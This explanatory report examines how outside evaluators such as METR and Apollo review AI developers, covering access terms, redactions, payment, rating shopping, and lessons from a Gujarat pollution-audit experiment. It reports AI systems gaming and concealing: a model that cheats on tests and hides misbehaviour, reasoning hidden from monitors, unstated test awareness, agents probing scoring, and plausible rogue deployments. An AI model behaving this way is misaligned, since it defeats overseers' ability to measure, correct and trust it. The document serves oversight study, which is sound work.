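Employees who dispute a safety claim can rarely take their evidence to an outside evaluator without risking their jobs. Evaluators therefore depend on the company for evidence and for permission to share their findings with the public. Reviews published since October 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause a catastrophe by acting on their own, show how much the terms companies set can vary.

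### Who chooses METR and who pays it

The developer usually decides whether METR can evaluate its models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of AI models since 2023, 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, which anyone can download. METR can't examine an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic unless the company grants access.

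Anthropic has not firmly promised to invite outside reviewers. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company commits only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews of its Risk Reports. Since April, its trustees have had to approve the reviewers, so management no longer chooses them alone.

METR accepts no payment for its reviews, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens (the units in which developers charge for using a model). In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. With that funding it could probably do without any one company's free tokens, but it would still need the company's permission to do a review, and a company that disliked one review could choose not to ask METR for another.

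Other evaluators do take money from the companies they assess. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as protection against blind spots. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensates assessors with funding or subsidised computing power, and this compensation never depends on the result. An assessor who hopes for more work may still be tempted to be lenient.

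### Anthropic's pilot sabotage report

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to commit sabotage that contributed to a later catastrophe. It sent METR a draft on 20 August and asked for public comments on the argument and its planned redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out ten weeks later.

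METR received the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's teams and sample data from earlier tests. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would rely on, for instance that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. Anthropic then let METR interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. This is a clever check, because those employees could contradict false answers. But METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

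The checklist exposed one error. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This matters because a model penalized for admitting bad intentions may learn to leave them out of its reasoning without giving them up. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but a company can be wrong about its own training and may not find out until someone asks.

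METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, but it had three significant disagreements with the argument:

- The model might act on bad aims without writing any reasoning about them, so staff who monitored its reasoning would see nothing unusual.
- It might recognise that it was being tested without writing this down, which would make its good behaviour in tests less reassuring.
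- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, so some might be easier than it assumed.

METR thought these points mattered little for Opus 4 because the model's abilities were so limited. That reasoning is weaker for more capable models, which is a good reason not to cite the review in support of later ones.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three and nine. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues before the review was published. The private exchange improved the company's report, but readers of the final review can't see many of the problems in the report's earlier draft.

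Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred in the public version. METR compared the two versions and found the redactions reasonable, since the missing details would have helped competitors or people seeking to misuse the models. The only redactions that affected METR's assessment concerned differences between models, including an estimate of how much more computing power Anthropic had effectively used to train Opus 4. METR couldn't verify that estimate directly, so the public has to rely on Anthropic for its accuracy.

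Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could also review METR's text before publication, and it made no changes. It again shared an unredacted sabotage report for a later model, Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but asked for more analysis in places.

### Rejecting the evidence and accepting the conclusion

METR was much harsher about the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that argued Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic based this argument partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI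 research before fully automating it.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic and its critics could therefore both cite the review truthfully, Anthropic as confirming its risk rating and critics as finding its case inadequate. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so this time outsiders could see what the company had got wrong.

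Anthropic's next Risk Report, from August, was 186 pages long. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence. METR reviewed the sections on these two risks separately. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says that METR questioned the methodology of the misalignment section but agreed that the risk was low.

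In its review of the section on automated research, published on 5 November, METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests into one number. METR estimated that the score of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, 12 months bring about as much progress as 23 months did before. Mowshowitz quotes the review at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

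METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It thought Anthropic's use of AI in research probably explained most of the current acceleration, but was less sure of this. The evidence included interviews and surveys in which staff said AI helped them dramatically. METR called these responses hard to interpret, consistent with its criticism of the February survey.

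METR and Anthropic both believe that research has accelerated, but they may disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier, had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company has crossed the threshold, though this was her reading of the review and the policy, and she was not on the review team. Mowshowitz adds that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

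METR had access to internal test scores, data on training and about 15 interviews with key staff, though Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. In exchange, the company could redact anything in METR's report of about 100 pages. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it. Readers therefore know that stronger evidence exists but can't judge it. Mowshowitz would like Congress to subpoena the full report.

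### What OpenAI could keep out of METR's reports

METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, before the company released it in August 2025. METR recommended clearer criteria for OpenAI's risk thresholds. Its summary of the review, prepared for publication in October, described OpenAI's response partly by comparing a published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI considered the draft confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR (2025) disclosed in a footnote that it had made this small edit, which removed information about how OpenAI had responded to criticism.

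The June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a warning that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR (2026) says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and leave conclusions about risk alone, and that it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An informal understanding is most likely to fail when a result would seriously damage the company, which is when the public most needs it to hold.

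METR had planned to measure Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, so the result depended on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
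| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR published all three estimates and called none of them robust. It still concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this favourable conclusion on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI, the company under review, had shared.

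METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's tendency to cheat and to conceal misbehaviour, since this suggested the company would notice worse behaviour too. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports this alongside a finding by Apollo Research, another evaluator, that Sol wrote far less often than its predecessor that it was being tested. Sol may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without writing this down. METR had a similar worry about future models, and said that ordinary tests before release couldn't resolve it because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

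### The Frontier Risk Report and two investigations at OpenAI

In early 2026 METR tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received non-public information about how the companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It wrote a private report for each company and then published the Frontier Risk Report in May. The companies could decide what non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, as METR explained in posts that Backlist reproduces.

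METR therefore could and did publish an unwelcome conclusion, that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. These terms protect the conclusion better than the terms for Sol, under which OpenAI could have blocked it. But if a company withholds the supporting evidence, outsiders have to rely on METR's reputation.

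Time was the main limit on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit first got two days at OpenAI's offices, then six in total after two more invitations. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

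OpenAI had said the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but after six days METR's team thought they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. Six days was probably too short to rule out other explanations. METR lists the investigation as a partnership with OpenAI, for which it took no payment.

METR and Redwood Research accepted much stricter terms for a separate study of OpenAI's monitoring system, conducted from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organization sent one researcher, whom OpenAI accompanied on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators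 had not verified this.

Keeping the flaws secret was sensible, since a detailed description could help an attacker. Secrecy about the redactions is harder to justify. A note that OpenAI had removed the details of a flaw would show readers that the summary was incomplete without helping an attacker.

The table compares the terms of METR's main reviews. METR took no payment for any of them. "Unconfirmed" means the terms are not established.

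| Review | What the reviewers saw | Main conclusion | Who could remove text | Whether they could disclose removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, staff answers | Risk very low; three significant issues | Anthropic | METR could report that Anthropic made no changes |
| Anthropic's February report on automated research, May 2026 | Report and extra non-public material | Risk very low; evidence inadequate | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
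| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence at four companies | Small rogue deployments plausible | Each company, for non-public evidence only | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Model with and without safeguards, its reasoning, OpenAI's written answers | Below the Critical level; no robust time horizon | OpenAI | METR disclosed OpenAI's right and said no conclusions changed |
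| Hugging Face break-in, August 2026 | Agents' records, during six days on site | Agents mainly tried to understand the scoring | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | Code, documents, some technical staff | New flaws found | OpenAI | No |
| Anthropic's August report on misalignment, October 2026 | Unconfirmed | Risk low; methodology questioned | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
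| Anthropic's August report on automated research, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Progress about twice as fast as before | Anthropic, without limit | Yes, and whether findings depended on them |

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI developer with nearly the same access as employees. They can see how a model behaved during training and in everyday use by staff, while evaluators who get the finished model for a few weeks see mostly test results. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

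Anthropic's first choice for an embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. The partnership conflicts with one of the conditions that a group of evaluators set in an open letter in September: an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses. Accenture can supply far more staff than a nonprofit, but a critical report could lose it other business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation contract.

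In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers much better access than METR had for earlier reviews. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, the researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove material only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe what kind of material was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

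These terms are also considerably better than the November review's, which let Anthropic redact anything. The exception for model architecture could still matter a lot. Korbak, Balesni and Wang were worried about designs that hide a model's reasoning, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's staff can't share architectural information with METR. METR might therefore have to infer a switch to such a design from the model's behaviour.

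METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. It therefore helps to know which tier an outside organisation was in when it assessed Claude.

Anthropic compares the system to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Unlike those banks, Anthropic volunteered for the arrangement and could presumably end it.

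### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give each evaluator a different task:

- **Apollo Research** will send six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of the monitoring system.
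- **Transluce** will assess whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are adequate. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) adds that in 2027 it plans to study how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of its findings.

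Mowshowitz observes that Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an audit. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to independently assess a company that might buy it.

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. They apply at five points between a question and a published finding:

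1. Apollo and OpenAI agree on the claims, models and periods to examine.
2. OpenAI provides code, data, training results and intermediate versions of models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that it can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.
3. Apollo talks to authorised employees. OpenAI selects them, though Apollo can suggest names.
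4. Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation, a statement confirming that the information is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose this and explain how it limits the conclusions.
5. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but again not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

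Suppose an authorised engineer tells Apollo that one training run rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. If Apollo finds the same thing in the training records, it can publish the finding without an attestation, subject to redactions. If the run took place outside the agreed period, Apollo may have no records to check and would need OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal but not what the engineer said.

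The attestation rule stops Apollo from publishing an offhand remark that turns out to be wrong, and it puts OpenAI on record, so the company can't later blame a false statement on a confused employee. But readers can't tell whether a refusal to attest matters unless they know roughly what OpenAI refused to attest. For example, "OpenAI declined one attestation about training incentives" is much more useful to them than "OpenAI declined some attestations".

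### Whether the agreements match the September pledges

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised, apart from the exception for architecture. OpenAI's agreements do not match Altman's pledge of employee-level access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the evaluation. Apollo's researchers also need OpenAI's approval for each employee they talk to, which an employee normally wouldn't need.

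Mowshowitz and Mother Jones conclude that OpenAI has fallen short. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support its criticism. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had said that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Apollo Research also wrote in October that embedded evaluators need persistent, deep access, but then accepted a four-month pilot.

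OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says they support its commitments under the White House Accord. That is plausible, since the Accord specifies little about outside assessments. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose capable evaluators when nobody forced it to, but he worries that OpenAI is quietly replacing Altman's strong pledge with a weak one by citing the Accord instead.

Companies have reason to be cautious. CNA reports that they fear evaluators' staff could take valuable information to rivals. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. These risks justify company laptops, background checks and limits on who sees a model's design, but not letting the company choose its reviewers.

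### How much assurance these reviews provide

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels that can be used to compare reviews. At level 1, the auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and takes much of the company's information on trust. At level 2, the auditor has deeper access to non-public information and takes less on trust. They consider this level a realistic near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 3, the auditor would verify much more of the evidence itself, and at level 4 it would check continuously.

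METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol belongs at level 1. It covered one model over a short period, mostly through the kind of remote connection customers use. METR also relied on OpenAI's written answers and could not confirm that OpenAI had reported every relevant incident.

The November review of Anthropic's research is harder to place, but it probably falls between levels 1 and 2. METR spent several months on it, combined many kinds of internal data and questioned staff, which goes well beyond testing a model. But Anthropic's employees collected much of the data and did some of the analysis, and the company withheld some information. METR's view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, so one more document might have changed it again.

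The public doesn't necessarily see more at a higher level. The November review rests on much better access than the Sol evaluation, so METR had to place less trust in the company. But Anthropic removed most of the review's best evidence, so readers have to place more trust in METR.

### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers test AI models through ordinary customer accounts, without an invitation from the company. The terms of service usually forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but safety tests often involve doing this. A researcher who shows that a chatbot will give dangerous instructions may therefore lose their account or be threatened with legal action.

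*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) asked developers for two promises. A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts for doing so. A researcher probably needs both, since a company can end a project by closing an account without going to court.

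Criminals could claim to be researchers, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants. They also suggest that people who lose their accounts should be able to appeal. Independent vetting would also stop a company from admitting only the researchers it likes.

Longpre and colleagues' *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Software companies have long handled security flaws in a similar way. Sharing is especially useful in AI because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one developer may leave others exposed.

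Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. In 2023 OpenAI began paying for reports of ordinary security flaws, but not for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic began paying invited researchers for jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous topics. Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promised not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test released models under certain conditions. This promise protects evaluators the company has accepted, so researchers it turns away are still covered only by the ordinary terms of service.

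Uninvited researchers can usually publish without showing the company a draft, which METR often can't do. But they can test only publicly available products, so they could not have tested the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, which was never available to the public.

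## What experiments show about auditor payment and readers' trust in labels

Uninvited researchers don't depend on an AI company, but evaluators with deeper access need its permission and sometimes take its money. Probably the best experimental evidence on how such dependence affects findings comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories that could no longer choose and pay their own pollution auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

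### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The written rules against cheating were strict. The regulator could strip dishonest auditors of their certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up readings.

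Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator in the regions around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly divided the plants into two groups and then removed those that turned out not to need an audit, which left 473. Of these, 240 continued under the old system and 233 entered a reformed one with four new features:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
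2. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

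Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors had reported readings just under the limit for 73% of the plants, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked suspicious or because a number near the limit was the easiest to invent.

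Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Firms that audited plants in both groups were much less likely to report compliance at the plants in the reformed system. A few bad firms therefore can't explain all the false reports, since the same firms became more honest when their incentives changed.

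About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those against plants just above it. Plants seem to have cut their pollution when an honest report would have exposed them to severe penalties. If the same is true of AI companies, making evaluators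 more honest will improve safety mainly where somebody punishes bad results.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. But they tested all four features as a package, so the experiment doesn't show that paying auditors from a pool would work by itself. They doubt that higher pay would have helped much without the repeat checks, since auditors could have kept the extra money or passed it back to the plants. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, though every auditor in the reformed system became eligible at the same time. The study also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking.

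### How honest reviewers can produce a misleading result

A company can get a misleading verdict even from honest reviewers if it chooses which verdict to publish. Economists call this rating shopping, a term from the credit rating market, where the seller of a bond pays an agency to rate how safe the bond is. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers could compare several agencies' ratings and publish the one they liked best.

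Skreta and Veldkamp's model of this market assumes that every agency gives an unbiased forecast. The agencies nearly agree about simple bonds, so a seller gains little by shopping for the highest rating, but their forecasts for complex bonds differ widely, and the highest may be far too optimistic. Sellers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, but ratings became inflated only shortly before the crisis, which Skreta and Veldkamp think growing complexity explains.

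If the agencies' errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of three forecasts is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. Publishing the highest forecast therefore adds an average bias of 0.85 points if the standard deviation is one point, and 8.5 points if it is ten.

Pressure from clients can also make individual ratings worse. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one rating agency in which an internal monitoring team judged complex debt more accurately than the business team did. Banning shopping for ratings would not remove this pressure, and pooled payment would not necessarily stop the shopping.

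In a simpler version with only passes and fails, suppose an AI system is unsafe and each of three independent reviewers has a 0.2 probability of wrongly passing it. The probability that all three fail it is 0.8³ = 0.512, so the company has a 1 − 0.512 = 0.488 chance of getting at least one pass. If it publishes only that pass, almost half of unsafe systems in this position will appear to have passed an independent review, compared with a fifth if the company could commission only one.

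If the company must disclose every review it commissions, the reviewers make as many mistakes as before, but readers can see the failures too. The chance that an unsafe system gets exactly one pass is 38.4%, two passes 9.6% and three passes 0.8%, so a buyer who insists on three passes would very rarely accept an unsafe system. The company would have to register each review before it knew the result, because otherwise it could hide a failed review.

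The calculation changes if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, for instance because they use similar tests. In the table, "partly shared" means all three reviewers reach the same verdict for the same reason half the time and judge independently the other half.

| Reviewers' errors | Company gets at least one pass to publish | All three reviewers pass the system |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 48.8% | 0.8% |
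| Partly shared | 34.4% | 10.4% |
| Identical | 20% | 20% |

When reviewers make the same errors, a company gains less by shopping around for a favorable review, but a buyer also learns less from seeing all the reviews. If every reviewer overlooks the same danger, three passes are no stronger evidence of safety than one.

AI developers may already have selected favorable scores to publish. BetaKit's *Cohere Labs head calls “unreliable” AI leaderboard rankings a “crisis”* describes a paper on LM Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. According to the paper, Meta privately tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model before release, and large developers could retract weak scores. LM Arena replied that the paper contained factual errors and that its pre-release testing policy had been public for some time. The paper came partly from researchers at Cohere, a competitor of Meta, and had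 not been peer reviewed when BetaKit covered it.

If the 27 versions' scores had differed only by chance, the best score would have been about two standard deviations too high. Some versions were presumably better than others, so the real bias was probably smaller. The paper proposed limiting private versions and banning the retraction of scores, much like the disclosure rule in the example.

### What carries over to AI

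The repeat checks would be the hardest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* explains that the auditors and the colleges used the same technology and procedures, so systematic gaps between their readings pointed to false reporting. Evaluators can recheck some AI claims this way. For example, a second team can send the same harmful requests to the same version of a model and count how many it refuses.

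Evaluators' accuracy is harder to check when the risk is a rare catastrophe. If a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 runs, a second team that repeats 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. An evaluator who did no work and reported no problem would therefore usually look as accurate as a careful one. Paying evaluators for accuracy could even make matters worse by drawing them towards minor risks that are easy to measure.

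In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results vary for more reasons when researchers test several interacting agents instead of a single model. Honest evaluators could therefore disagree widely about the same system. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, shopping for ratings is most profitable when there is such disagreement.

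An overseer could instead test the evaluators. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. An AI regulator could hide a known flaw in a copy of a model and ask evaluators to examine the copy. This would expose lazy or incompetent evaluators, but it would test only for the kinds of flaw the regulator had thought of.

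Gujarat also had many more auditors to choose from than AI does. In the first year, 42 firms audited the plants in the study, and more of them volunteered for the reformed system than it needed. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a small, close-knit AI research community in which evaluators and company staff often know each other. For example, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had ended, which rules out one conflict during the investigation. But random assignment among a few organisations would not remove ties like this. People who share training and colleagues may also overlook the same dangers.

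Access is an even bigger difference between the Gujarat audits and AI evaluations. A plant in Gujarat that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity, though in practice around 30% of plants submitted none in a given year, some because they claimed to be exempt. Plants had no right to insist on a friendlier auditor. An AI developer can usually decline to invite an evaluator back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators feel they have to be careful because they want companies to "let us back in". Pooled funding would not change evaluators' dependence on developers for access.

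### Pooled funding and random assignment

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, July 2025) proposed that the leading companies jointly finance an AI Assessment Fund. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For a company that spends $19 billion to $100 billion, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million a year.

The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no assessor would negotiate a fee with the company it examined. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to meet entry requirements and change companies after a set period, and they would have a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, to provide the initial funding.

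Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, wants governments as well as companies to contribute to a pooled fund that pays assessors. She compares the current system to bond ratings before 2008. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has also endorsed pooled payment, although the company plans to pay its embedded evaluator, Accenture, directly. Pooled payment would prevent a company from rewarding a lenient assessor with a larger fee. But if contributions are voluntary, a large company could threaten to leave the fund after a harsh report, and the fund's managers might then choose gentler assessors.

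Koivula and Tlaie's fund would select assessors itself instead of drawing them at random, and there are good reasons to do so. An expert on biological weapons may be unable to assess a company's defences against hackers, and a newly assigned team needs months to understand a developer's internal systems. Duflo and colleagues foresaw a similar problem with financial auditors, who must learn a client's books, and suggested assigning them for longer than a year. An AI fund could draw at random from the teams qualified for each task and keep the chosen team for two or three years. The company could object to an assessor with a documented conflict of interest or poor security, but should not be able to reject one for being critical.

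A random draw also needs a list of qualified evaluators. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has signed one law that sets standards for independent verification organisations and another that creates a registry of evaluators. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which a commentary in Fortune (2026) praises for creating a market in independent verification. Such a market could draw experts out of the AI companies, where most of them now work. But without a rule on disclosure or assignment, having more evaluators might also make it easier for companies to shop for a favourable opinion.

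Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements would prevent tests that companies run just for show. In Gujarat, compulsory audits produced a lot of worthless paperwork under the old system, but the reformed audits were also compulsory and worked much better. This suggests that the design of a requirement matters more than whether there is one.

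Others would leave the matter to the industry. A White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and need to agree on what they want. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Competitors would have no reason to be lenient, but they might exaggerate faults, and few companies would show a rival their most valuable secrets. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the industry had not yet settled who should fund evaluators or what access they should get.

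The Gujarat experiment would be hard to repeat on the developers of the most advanced models, because there are too few of them for a random comparison to mean much. Far more companies build chatbots on other developers' models. Singapore, which has accredited its first five testing firms, could randomly assign testers to some of these companies, let the rest choose their own, and have a different team repeat a sample of the tests. This would show whether letting companies choose their testers affects the results for ordinary faults such as leaked personal data, but it would reveal little about catastrophic risks.

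### Whether readers trust labels for good reasons

Better audits help users only if users respond sensibly to the resulting label. In an early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about AI in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. Labels made participants more willing to trust and use the AI in both, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy but was less able to settle doubts about how well the AI performed.

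*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski et al., 2024) reports a later experiment that found less enthusiasm for seals. They generally did not raise participants' trust in an AI system, but trust did rise among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. This reaction is sensible if the institution deserves its reputation, but it could also lead people to trust a famous consulting firm's seal more than one from a small nonprofit that had examined the system far more thoroughly.

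Both studies measured how much people trusted a system, but neither tested whether that trust was warranted. The larger effect in high-stakes situations is helpful only if the labels are accurate. Inaccurate labels would lead people to rely on unsafe systems where mistakes do the most damage.

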